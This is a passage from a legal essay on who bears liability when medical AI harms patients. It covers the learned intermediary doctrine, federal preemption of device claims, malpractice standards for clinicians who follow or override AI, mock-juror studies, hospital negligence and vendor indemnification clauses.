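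The two defences are also in tension. To avoid product liability, the vendor says that its software is an information service. To use the learned intermediary doctrine, it says that the software resembles a prescription device. Lawyers can argue both as alternatives, but the patient can quote each argument against the other.

### Can clinicians judge a system whose reasoning is hidden?

A clinician who reviews the output carefully may still be unable to tell whether it is right. Tschider (2025), in *Healthcare AI's Unlearned Intermediaries*, warns that courts will deny patients fair compensation if they rely on physicians' expertise and the FDA's decisions when neither offers much protection against AI errors. Schweikart (2021), in *Who Will Be Liable for Medical Malpractice in the Future?*, notes that if nobody can follow the system's reasoning, a court may be unable to decide whether that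 reasoning was sound or whether the physician should have relied on it.

Xu thinks the problem is worse with large language models, because they can invent convincing reasons for a wrong answer. In Xu's main example, a physician asks a model how much of the blood thinner apixaban to give an 82-year-old who weighs 58 kilograms and has poor kidney function. The prescribing information recommends a reduced dose for patients who meet two of three criteria, and this patient meets all three. The model recommends the full dose and cites a guideline that does not exist. The busy physician approves the dose, and the patient has a severe haemorrhage.

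The example is less damaging to the doctrine than it appears. The physician did not need to understand how the model worked, because the drug's label contained the right answer, but they lacked the time to check it. A radiologist can likewise check a triage program's result by looking at the scan. Hidden reasoning is a bigger obstacle when a clinician has no other way to check the answer. Schweikart describes Deep Patient, a system trained on the records of about 700,000 people that predicted diseases from patterns in hospital data. A doctor who reads the same record may see nothing that confirms or contradicts the prediction.

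Defenders of the doctrine can also reply that doctors have always prescribed treatments they don't fully understand. Aspirin was on sale for more than seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Scientists still do not know exactly how electroconvulsive therapy relieves depression, but the California Supreme Court applied the doctrine to an electroconvulsive device in *Himes*. Doctors can use these treatments responsibly because they know how often the treatments work, what harm they cause and which patients are most at risk. Maxine Cornish's doctors, for example, could have acted on a proper warning without knowing how Aralen damaged the eye. Schweikart reports a similar argument from the investor Vijay Pande, who argues that human experts cannot fully explain their own conclusions either.

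The comparison with drugs works only if doctors have similar evidence about AI, and they often do not. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) notes that the FDA requires clinical trials for new drugs but does not require companies to test most AI devices on patients. Evans and Pasquale write that developers strongly resist sharing their training data and will provide summary statistics at most. Still, *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) observes that the system leaves much of the work of ensuring safe use to individual clinicians.

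A clinician needs to know more than a program's average accuracy to act as a learned intermediary. Suppose a triage program misses 5 of every 100 bleeds, and all five are among the ten patients who recently had brain surgery. The vendor can put that in its warning, and a radiologist can then disregard the program for those patients and rely on it more for everyone else. The radiologist really is a learned intermediary here, much like a doctor who knows that a drug is dangerous for people with kidney disease. But if the five misses occur at random among patients who look like all the others, the error rate only helps the radiologist decide whether to use the program at all, not when to distrust it.

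To find out which situation applies, researchers would need error rates for different kinds of patients, collected in hospitals like those that use the system. They would also need to show clinicians a mix of right and wrong outputs and measure whether the clinicians reject the wrong ones more often. If so, the doctrine's defenders would have a good case for that system. If clinicians rejected both at about the same rate, their approval would add little protection, and Tschider's concern would be justified. The answer could easily differ between a CT triage program and a language model that recommends doses.

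A court can take account of this problem without abandoning the doctrine. A patient could argue that a vendor's warning to clinicians was inadequate if the vendor knew that its software performed badly for certain groups but disclosed only its average performance. This approach may be more useful than requiring vendors to warn patients directly, since most patients are even less able than their doctors to evaluate an AI system.

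Evans and Pasquale propose a more aggressive claim. If a vendor says it designed its software so that physicians could independently review its recommendations, but physicians cannot do so, the product departs from its intended design. The patient could then claim a manufacturing defect, which the learned intermediary doctrine does not cover. The patient's lawyer could test this by asking the physician in court to explain how the software reached its recommendation. A vendor would probably answer that the software worked as its engineers intended and that the patient's real complaint was about the marketing.

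### How the product reached the market

For some medical devices, a court may never reach these questions because federal law blocks the patient's claim, which is called preemption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from, or add to, the federal ones. A jury's decision that a device needed a safer design or a stronger warning can count as such a requirement. Two Supreme Court cases about Medtronic products show why the outcome depends on how the FDA reviewed the device.

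In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), Lora Lohr sued after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The Supreme Court allowed her claims to proceed because the FDA had checked whether the device was equivalent to an older one and had not required a particular design. The Court noted that 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval, the much stricter process for the riskiest devices.

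Charles Riegel's heart catheter, which had premarket approval, burst during an operation. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked his claims, including those about the catheter's design and labelling. The FDA had approved that specific device as safe and effective, and the manufacturer could not make changes affecting safety without the agency's permission. A jury that required a different label would have added to the federal requirements.

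Patients can still sue over an approved device if the manufacturer broke federal rules. The Products Liability Law Reporter describes a suit over a HeartMate 3 heart pump, another device with premarket approval. The family alleged that the pump's locking arms were bent out of their FDA-approved shape, and the judge refused to dismiss the case. Patients might have a similar claim against an AI vendor that installed a different version of its model from the approved one.

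The learned intermediary defence therefore matters less for devices with premarket approval, because federal law already blocks most claims about their warnings. It can decide the case for a device with 510(k) clearance, since state claims survive. Most medical AI appears to have this kind of clearance. According to Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation cited by Reuters, makers of AI devices usually satisfy the FDA by pointing to older devices, including ones without any AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Health Care* (Griffin, 2021) lists several surgical robots that also used the 510(k) route, among them the Ion and Monarch systems for examining the lungs. *Lohr* and *Riegel* do not settle whether federal law blocks state claims about devices that enter through De Novo classification, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk device.

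Preemption can apply whether or not a clinician takes part in the decision. If the vendor of the autonomous CT software obtained premarket approval, federal law would block most design and warning claims even though nobody read the scans. That approval would require much stronger evidence than the cheaper 510(k) route, but a vendor that chooses 510(k) gives up this protection and so has more reason to keep a doctor involved.

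### The surgical navigation suits

Two lawsuits in Texas may test some of these defences. Both concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to the system. According to Reuters, the FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries in about three years before the change, and at least 100 since. These reports are unconfirmed and do not establish that the AI caused any of the malfunctions or injuries.

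Erin Ralph had a stroke after a sinus operation in June 2022. She alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, leading to injury of a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Donna Fernihough had a stroke in May 2023, on the day the same surgeon operated on her. She claims in her suit that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and says it distributed the system but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. Both cases were continuing when Reuters reported on them in February 2026. The law firm Morgan & Morgan has been advertising to other patients who may have had surgery with TruDi.

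Ralph's case also shows how hard it can be to find out what went wrong inside an AI system. Manatt's *AI Litigation Update* reports that she sought evidence about the AI component before suing, which Texas law sometimes allows. The trial court granted her request, but the Texas Court of Appeals directed it to withdraw the order (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). She had to sue without that evidence, and Mello and Guha found that patients' claims tend to fail when they cannot identify a specific defect.

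A surgeon was in charge of both operations, so a learned intermediary defence is an obvious response to any claim that the companies failed to warn the patients. Fernihough's suit might strengthen that defence, because she alleges that the surgeon told Acclarent about unresolved problems before it added the AI, which Reuters could not confirm. If that is true, he already knew about at least some of the risks, and a better warning might have changed nothing. But Acclarent paid him more than $550,000 as a consultant between 2014 and 2024, so a jury might doubt that his judgment was independent. The defence would not answer the claim that the software was defective. Ralph's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If TruDi gave him the wrong position, he was relying on it for the information he needed to notice the mistake.

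## When is a clinician negligent for following or overriding an AI?

A patient who sues a surgeon for trusting a faulty navigation system, or a radiologist for dismissing a correct AI alert, has to show that a competent doctor in that specialty would have acted differently. Courts have said little about what this standard of care requires of doctors who use AI. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that experts see few established precedents in fields like radiology. Most of the evidence therefore comes from general malpractice law and from experiments in which members of the public act as jurors.

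### Custom and reasonable care

In most negligence cases, a defendant who followed the usual practice of their trade can still lose. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic reason in 1932, in a case about tugboats that lacked radios and so missed a storm warning. He wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

Doctors traditionally had more protection. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) explains that twentieth-century legal scholars agreed that customary medical practice set the standard of care, so a doctor who did what other doctors usually did was not negligent. Supporters of this rule thought lay jurors should not condemn a treatment that most doctors use, and that doctors would put their patients' interests ahead of their own income. A Wisconsin court even said that customary care need not be "scientifically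 tested or proven effective".

Many states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, which may differ from what doctors usually do. By 2000, twelve jurisdictions had expressly rejected reliance on custom and nine others had endorsed a reasonable physician standard. Peters adds that a majority of states now use similarly worded model jury instructions, even where the appeal courts still refer to custom. The American Law Institute adopted this approach in 2024. Its new Restatement requires doctors to provide care that their peers would consider competent in a comparable situation, according to Epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025). UNLV's *Chapter 4.B.1* says that custom informs this standard but does not determine it.

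The choice between the two standards could decide a case about AI. Suppose one in ten radiology departments uses software that detects brain bleeds, and good studies show that it prevents missed diagnoses. A custom standard protects a radiologist who works without the software from liability because most radiologists do the same, but under a reasonable care standard the patient can argue that this common practice is outdated. A reasonable care standard can also protect doctors who use AI early. Peters, who advised the Restatement's drafters and strongly supports the change, argues that it makes scientifically defensible innovations safer for the doctors who try them.

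In either type of state, the jury usually must choose between the two sides' expert witnesses. These experts rarely know what proportion of the profession would have acted as the defendant did, and one physician-lawyer has suggested that only a national survey could determine that proportion. Patients also differ so much that there may be no usual practice for a given case. Peters finds that even courts that officially follow custom often let experts testify simply that the care was or was not "acceptable". Such testimony is likely to be common in AI cases, since doctors have had little time to develop a custom for responding to an alert they disagree with.

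### Eight possible cases

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the legal scholars W. Nicholson Price II, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen, is the best-known analysis of how these rules apply to AI. Its example is a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. In a later version of the example, the usual dose is 900 mg every three weeks, and the AI recommends either that or an unusual 4,500 mg. The analysis assumes that one dose will help the patient and the other will harm her. There are eight possible cases, depending on which dose the AI recommends, which dose would help, and whether the doctor follows the recommendation.

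| AI recommends | AI is | Doctor | Dose given | Patient | Doctor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose | Right | Follows | Usual | Does well | No claim |
| Usual dose | Right | Rejects | Unusual | Suffers harm | Probably liable |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Follows | Usual | Suffers harm | Probably not liable |
| Usual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Unusual | Does well | No claim |
| Unusual dose | Right | Follows | Unusual | Does well | No claim |
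| Unusual dose | Right | Rejects | Usual | Suffers harm | Probably not liable |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Follows | Unusual | Suffers harm | Probably liable |
| Unusual dose | Wrong | Rejects | Usual | Does well | No claim |

A patient who does well has no injury to sue over, so the doctor is not liable in four of the eight cases. In the other four, liability depends only on the dose the doctor gave. A doctor who gave 900 mg, the standard of care, is probably not liable even if the AI correctly recommended 4,500 mg, while one who gave 4,500 mg is probably liable even if the AI recommended it.

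The AI's advice therefore makes no difference to the doctor's legal position, and a cautious doctor will give the usual dose whatever it recommends. MedTech Dive reported the scholars' concern that doctors might use AI only to confirm decisions they had already made. Used that way, the AI might still catch a doctor about to enter the wrong dose by mistake, but any ability it has to find better treatments is wasted. Suppose the AI recommends the unusual dose for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A doctor who always follows it harms 10 patients and may be liable to all of them, while one who always rejects it harms 90 and probably isn't liable to any.

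This could change as doctors come to rely on AI. Price, Gerke and Cohen expected the change to happen in stages. HealthExec quotes their prediction that relying on AI would become a defence well before doctors became liable for rejecting its advice. The reason is a rule that protects doctors who follow the practice of a respectable minority of the profession. Once a respectable minority gives unusual doses on an AI's recommendation, a doctor who does so has a defence. Rejecting the recommendation becomes risky only when almost all doctors follow it, because until then a respectable minority still gives the usual dose.

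Professional societies could speed this up by recommending particular systems in their guidelines. Consulting AI would probably become standard one use at a time, and it might do so for reading head scans long before choosing chemotherapy doses. Even then, doctors could not follow the AI blindly. No competent doctor would give a pregnant woman a large dose of thalidomide for mild nausea because an AI recommended it.

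The law, which at first encourages doctors to ignore unusual advice from an AI, would then encourage them to accept it. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau have warned that doctors who routinely defer to AI for legal reasons could lose the skills they need to notice when the AI gets worse. The respectable minority rule makes this less likely for some time, since it lets doctors keep using their own methods.

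### How jurors judge unusual treatment

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested whether potential jurors agree with the 2019 analysis. In March 2020 they recruited a nationally representative sample of US adults for an online experiment based on the ovarian cancer example. Each participant read one of four versions, in which the AI recommended the usual or the unusual dose and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient suffered harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less blame. The researchers excluded about a third of the 2,060 people who finished, mostly for failing comprehension questions, but including them did not change the main results.

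Stremitzer and others repeated the experiment in 2023 with new samples of US and German adults. They also recruited doctors from four German academic hospitals in 2023 and 2024, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. The table gives the average ratings and the number of participants analysed in both studies.

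| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

As the 2019 analysis predicted, participants were most critical of doctors who rejected advice to give the usual dose. The analysis also implied that a doctor should be much safer rejecting an unusual recommendation than accepting it, but the experiments don't support this. In 2020, US participants slightly preferred doctors who accepted the unusual dose. In the later samples, the difference was so small that the researchers treated the two choices as equivalent.

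In 2020, doctors who followed the AI scored higher than doctors who gave the same dose against its advice. Those who gave 4,500 mg scored 5.09 if the AI had recommended it and 3.87 if they had overruled the AI. The difference was 1.22 points at that dose and at 900 mg. Keeping to the usual dose raised scores by less, 0.68 points. By 2023, among US adults, the effect of following the AI had shrunk to 0.42 points and the effect of keeping to the usual dose to 0.29.

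Hindsight may explain part of the preference for following the AI. Because the patient always suffered harm, the AI's advice turned out to be correct whenever a doctor rejected it. The experiment therefore cannot separate disapproval of overruling a computer from disapproval of rejecting correct advice. It also had no version without AI, so it cannot show whether a doctor would be safer from liability without the software.

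### How jurors judge a missed diagnosis

The 2019 analysis fits treatment better than diagnosis. The standard of care for a radiologist looking for a brain bleed is to read the scan competently, so there is no choice between a usual and an unusual option. An AI alert is evidence that the bleed was visible and that the radiologist had a reason to look again.

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues studied this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. They recruited 1,334 US adults, according to 2 Minute Medicine, and described two lawsuits against radiologists. One radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. The other had missed a lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the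 abnormality or missed it too, and some participants were also told the AI's error rate.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the brain bleed case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50 percent when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 percent when the AI had flagged it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 percent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it. For the bleed, a correct alert therefore raised the share siding with the patient by about 17 percentage points compared with using no AI, while an AI that also missed the bleed lowered it by only about 6. Bernstein calls the first effect an "AI penalty".

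Some penalty for ignoring a correct alert is reasonable, because the radiologist had more warning than one who worked alone. But jurors may not realise how often a competent radiologist has to overrule the software. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and the AI flags 45 of them along with 55 patients who don't have one. A radiologist who accepted all 100 alerts would be wrong 55 times.

Telling participants about the AI's errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist. In the case where both the AI and the radiologist missed a bleed, support for the patient fell from half to a third when participants learned the false omission rate, which is the share of scans marked normal by the AI that contain a bleed. Bernstein attributes this to people's tendency to think of AI as magic until someone tells them it makes mistakes. Participants might also have reasoned that the bleed must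 have been hard to see, since the software seldom misses one. Bettelheim reports that disclosing error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with a correct alert.

Bernstein's group then tested whether radiologists could reduce the penalty by changing how they work. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed. The AI had flagged the scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, they read it first without the AI and then again with it. Among participants given the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (74.7 percent) decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with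 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) of those given the two-reading version.

The radiologist who read the scan twice made the same mistake as the one who read it once, and the patient suffered the same injury. Participants apparently gave credit for the extra care, or for forming an independent opinion before looking at the AI's. That credit may be deserved if reading first without the AI makes radiologists less likely to accept its errors, but this experiment did not measure accuracy. It also did not test cases in which the AI misses the abnormality, as AJMC (2026) points out. Reading every scan twice also takes time, which many hospitals hope AI will save. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that the researchers advise radiology practices to weigh efficiency against the effect on liability.

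### The argument about calibrated reliance

A doctor using an advisory system can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that doctors are expected to avoid both mistakes without the means to do so. They would need what is often called calibrated reliance, which is trusting the system more when it is more likely to be right. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), the three researchers think this expectation puts an "almost superhuman" burden on doctors, since AI systems seldom reveal how they reach their recommendations. Myers summarises the complaint he hears from doctors as "Sometimes it's right and sometimes it's wrong, and I don't know when or why."

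They also cite research in which people consistently saw the physician as more liable than the AI vendor, the healthcare organisation or the regulator. Bettelheim quotes their explanation that people think the human operator controls how the technology is used. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes the doctor's position as "no-win".

A doctor who makes a reasonable mistake is not negligent, so malpractice law does not demand perfect judgment about when to trust AI. The experiments also suggest that jurors are harsher on doctors who wrongly reject AI advice than on those who wrongly accept it. US participants in 2020 were fairly forgiving of a doctor who accepted wrong advice to give the usual dose, and much harsher on one who rejected correct advice to give it. In the brain bleed case, radiologists fared better when both they and the AI were wrong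 than when only they were wrong. A doctor who worries mainly about juries would therefore learn to agree with the AI more often rather than learn when to trust it.

When an AI flags a scan, the doctor can also order another test instead of following or overriding the alert. A radiologist who thinks the alert is false may still request a follow-up scan, because the patient or insurer pays for the scan, while the radiologist would be blamed for a missed bleed. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

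Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers want healthcare organisations to do more to help clinicians evaluate AI advice. They suggest checklists, simulation training, and tracking patients' outcomes to find out where the AI does well or badly. Tracking seems the most useful for teaching clinicians when to trust the AI. A radiologist who knows that most false alerts in their hospital come from harmless calcium deposits can dismiss those alerts with some confidence, and can explain why in court. Researchers have separately tested how often clinicians catch an AI's errors.

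### From mock jurors to real lawsuits

The percentages from these experiments don't measure a real doctor's chance of losing a lawsuit. The participants read a short summary and answered individually, whereas a jury hears days of evidence and has to agree on a verdict. In the chemotherapy experiments, participants also knew that the treatment had caused the harm, which the doctor's lawyers would often dispute.

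Expert testimony could change the results considerably. Tobia and colleagues note that real jurors would normally hear one expert who favoured taking the AI's advice and another who opposed it. In a case about a missed bleed, the radiologist's expert could show the jury how faint the bleed was and explain how many of the software's alerts are false. The patient's expert could point to the spot the software had marked. The experiments don't show which expert jurors would find more convincing.

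Many cases never reach a jury. Judges can dismiss a claim that lacks adequate expert support, and they decide whether jurors hear about the AI's output or its error rate. Most of the remaining cases settle, but settlements depend partly on what lawyers think a jury would do. If both sides applied the *NEJM AI* percentages to a $1 million case, a correct alert would raise the expected value of the patient's claim from about $560,000 to $729,000, and the radiologist's insurer would probably offer more to avoid a trial. In practice, lawyers would adjust those figures for everything the experiment left out.

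Tobia and colleagues note that a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed. Suppose a doctor thinks that following the AI has an 80 percent chance of harming a patient, while rejecting it has a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that an injured patient would win 30 percent of the time if the doctor had followed the AI, and 60 percent of the time if the doctor had rejected it. Following the AI then carries a 24 percent risk of liability (0.8 × 0.3), and rejecting it carries a 12 percent risk (0.2 × 0.6). A doctor with good reason to think the AI is wrong is therefore still safer overruling it, and the bias towards agreement matters most when the doctor is unsure.

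Bernstein says in a Penn State announcement that perceptions of AI, and their effect on human liability, are changing quickly. The smaller effects among US adults in 2023 fit that view, although the two samples may have differed in other ways. The German results are some evidence that the pattern is not limited to American jurors. Tacconelli and colleagues found that doctors were also more critical of a colleague who rejected standard advice, though they were more lenient overall. The sample of doctors was smaller than planned.

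### A record of disagreement

When a radiologist working alone misses a bleed, the patient's lawyer has the scan and needs an expert to testify that the bleed was visible. If an advisory AI system flagged the bleed, the lawyer may also have a record of the flag and of the radiologist dismissing it. Some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*. Breast radiologists discuss whether to do this on *The Reading Room Podcast* (Hall, 2026).

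If the software correctly flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it, the stored AI result is the vendor's best evidence that its product worked and that the radiologist caused the injury. If the software also missed the bleed, the stored result helps the radiologist a little and gives the patient a reason to sue the vendor. A hospital that stored no AI results would therefore protect radiologists who wrongly overrule the software, but deprive other radiologists of evidence that the software made the same mistake they did.

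Vendors can make the record fairer to radiologists. Software could hide its result until the radiologist has entered an initial opinion, then save both, which would document the two readings that made mock jurors more lenient. Vendors could also add a field for the radiologist's reason for dismissing an alert. A note that a bright spot is calcium and has not changed since last year's scan would give a defence expert a specific reason to support. But if the radiologist has to write such a note for every false alert, accepting the alert and ordering another scan may be quicker.

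## What does the hospital answer for, and how do contracts move the loss?

The hospital, rather than the radiologist, usually chooses the software, sets the number of scans to read in a shift and decides which AI results to keep. If the radiologist misses a brain bleed, the patient can sue the hospital for the radiologist's negligence, through vicarious liability, or for its own negligence. The hospital's contract with the vendor may change who ultimately pays.

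### Liability for staff

A hospital is vicariously liable for the negligence of its employees but generally not of independent contractors. Many American radiologists belong to independent groups that contract with hospitals, and some read scans remotely for hospitals they have never visited. In the earlier $1 million example, a hospital that employs the radiologist owes $800,000, which covers both its own share of the fault and the radiologist's. If the radiologist is a contractor and each defendant owes only its own share, the hospital may owe $100,000.

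The patient can try to close this gap with the doctrine of apparent authority, which makes a hospital liable for a contractor it presented as its own. In *Popovich v. Allina Health System* (2020), a case about emergency care, the Minnesota Supreme Court held that patients can rely on this doctrine if they looked to the hospital for treatment rather than to a particular doctor. CT patients rarely choose or even meet their radiologist, so many could pass that test. Some courts are stricter and ask whether the patient would have refused care from a contractor. Hospitals often have patients sign forms stating that the doctors are not employees.

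In the autonomous version, the hospital has no radiologist's mistake to answer for. Schweikart suggests that a hospital could not be vicariously liable for a fully autonomous AI either, because it would not control the system. The patient would probably have to prove that the hospital itself was careless.

### The hospital's own negligence

The leading case on a hospital's own negligence is *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). Dorrence Darling broke his leg playing college football, and the doctor on emergency duty put it in a plaster cast. Darling's toes became swollen, dark and cold. After two weeks he moved to a hospital in St. Louis, where surgeons eventually amputated the leg below the knee. The doctor settled, and the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a $110,000 judgment against the hospital. The jury could reasonably have found that the nurses checked Darling's circulation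 too rarely, which would make the hospital vicariously liable. It could also have found that the hospital was itself negligent for not reviewing the doctor's work or requiring him to consult a specialist.

In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court required hospitals to keep their equipment safe and adequate, choose competent doctors, oversee everyone who treats patients and enforce policies that ensure good care. To hold a hospital liable, the patient must show that it knew or should have known about the problem. Courts have been more reluctant to make hospitals supervise individual treatment decisions as they happen, so they are unlikely to require a hospital to check every AI recommendation.

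It is less clear how far a hospital must investigate the products it uses. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital* (1996), a case about defective jaw implants, the New Mexico Court of Appeals refused to hold the hospital strictly liable for an implant that the treating doctor had selected. The court left open whether the hospital should have looked into the implant's safety, but worried that such research might cost a lot and repeat the FDA's work with less data. Both concerns are weaker for the CT software, because the hospital chose it and a local test would show how well it works on this hospital's scanners and patients, which the FDA cannot know.

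A hospital must also maintain its software once it is in use. Mello and Guha's review for Stanford HAI includes *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which the plaintiffs alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because that software handled administrative functions, the plaintiffs could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice. This can help a patient considerably, since many states cap malpractice damages or require an expert's support before a case can begin.

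### A hospital that never tested its software

Suppose the vendor's studies show that its CT software catches 95 of every 100 bleeds. At this hospital it catches only 80, because the scanners are older and produce noisier images. The hospital could have discovered this by running the software on a few hundred past scans with known diagnoses, but it relied on the vendor's figure.

The patient would argue that a reasonable hospital would have run the test, which is cheap compared with the harm it could prevent. Other hospitals' practice may support this argument. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* study, Nong and colleagues found that 65 percent of US hospitals used predictive models, and that 61 percent of those had checked the models' accuracy on their own data. Guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, may also support the argument. In 2025 the Commission and the Coalition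 for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, recommended that hospitals monitor the quality of their AI tools. The court in *Darling* let the jury consider accreditation standards as evidence of reasonable care, and a court could treat this guidance similarly.

*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary in *JAMA*, points out that a doctor could use the guidance to argue that the hospital is responsible. That would be hard on hospitals without the staff or money to follow the guidance. A small rural hospital, for example, may have no data scientist and too few bleeds to measure the software's accuracy. A jury could take this into account, but the patient could reply that a hospital unable to test the software should not have let it work unsupervised.

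Proving that the missing test caused the injury is harder, particularly in the advisory version, where the hospital would point out that a radiologist was going to read the scan anyway. The patient would have to show that the scan waited too long in the queue, or that the radiologist read it less carefully because the software had not flagged it. In the autonomous version, the patient can argue that no sensible hospital would have let the software issue normal reports by itself after learning that it missed one bleed in five.

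Mello and Guha advise hospitals to match their monitoring to the risk, which depends partly on how likely someone is to catch an error before it hurts a patient. By that standard, the autonomous version needs much closer monitoring than the advisory one. A hospital that saves money on radiologists would therefore have to spend some of it on testing.

### "Hold harmless" clauses

These rules determine what each party owes the patient. The hospital and the vendor can agree in advance to divide the cost differently between themselves, usually through an indemnification clause.

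Ross Koppel, a sociologist, and David Kreda, a software designer, reported in *JAMA* in 2009 that vendors of electronic health records used "hold harmless" clauses to shift liability to hospitals and clinicians, even when these users had followed the vendor's instructions. The vendors argued that clinicians are learned intermediaries, whose training should let them notice a software error before it harms anyone. Koppel and Kreda objected that clinicians often cannot detect a flaw buried in a program. The American Medical Informatics Association later called it unethical for vendors to use such clauses to escape responsibility for defects in their products.

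The hold harmless clauses protected vendors more broadly than the learned intermediary doctrine, which is a defense only against claims about warnings. Such a clause can also cover design defects, and the vendor may not have to prove that it warned anyone.

To see how different contract terms move the loss, suppose again that the patient wins $1 million, with 70 percent of the fault on an employed radiologist, 20 percent on the vendor and 10 percent on the hospital. The patient collects the full amount from the hospital, which then seeks the vendor's share from the vendor. The $60,000 cap is an invented figure, equal to one year's software fees.

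| Contract term | Hospital's final cost | Vendor's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement about losses | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Hospital holds the vendor harmless | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Vendor's liability to the hospital has a $60,000 cap | $940,000 | $60,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies the hospital for the whole loss | $0 | $1,000,000 |

A contract can matter more than the jury's division of fault. A vendor with a hold harmless clause ends up paying nothing whether the jury assigns it 20 percent of the blame or 60 percent, provided that the hospital can afford to reimburse it. Because the hospital bears the loss either way, the vendor has less reason to prefer an advisory design, and the hospital has the stronger motive to insist on one.

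### What AI contracts contain

Hospitals and vendors rarely publish their contracts, so it is hard to tell how common these terms are for AI. Much of the available evidence is advice to buyers. In 2024 Mello and Guha thought hospitals had strong bargaining power because many AI developers were competing for contracts and access to patient data. They suggested that the developer should pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital for errors caused by poor deployment or misuse. They also recommended that contracts require minimum insurance, set out the hospital's monitoring duties and make the developer explain how it validated the model.

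A contract clause that divides losses between output and deployment can be hard to apply because the two can be hard to separate. In the Cerner case, the hospital had set the 10 a.m. start time for orders, while Cerner controlled the screen that displayed a different time. Under such a clause, each could have blamed the other. The same dispute could arise over the CT software if the vendor's model struggles with noisy images and the hospital ran it on old scanners. A more precise contract could name the scanners on which the vendor guarantees the model's accuracy.

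General-purpose AI often comes with terms that the user cannot negotiate. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024, for example, required individual users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. They limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. A large hospital system would normally sign a separate agreement, but a doctor who consulted ChatGPT through a personal account would have had only these terms.

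A contract clause that requires human review can shift a loss to the hospital even if it doesn't mention money. If the hospital promises that a radiologist will read every scan, the vendor can refuse to indemnify it for an injury that happened because no one read the scan. If the hospital gives its radiologists so many scans that they approve normal reports in bulk, the software works in practice like an autonomous system, but under the contract it is an advisory system that the hospital misused. The vendor therefore benefits legally from the promise even if it does nothing to make careful review possible.

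### What contracts cannot do

The patient did not sign the contract between the hospital and the vendor, so the contract generally cannot stop the patient from suing the vendor. A cap on the vendor's liability to the hospital does not limit what the vendor owes the patient either. If the vendor owes the patient $200,000 under several liability, it must pay the full amount even if the cap is $60,000. A hold harmless clause lets the vendor claim the money from the hospital afterwards, but the vendor bears the loss if the hospital is bankrupt.

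However, a contract can weaken the patient's case indirectly. In *Sampson*, the heart screening case, a licensing agreement helped the developer defeat a negligence claim, although the patient had no say in that agreement. A hospital's promise of human review may protect the vendor less if the vendor's usage logs show that the hospital is breaking the promise, much as Wyeth's knowledge of how clinics worked counted against the company in *Reyes*.

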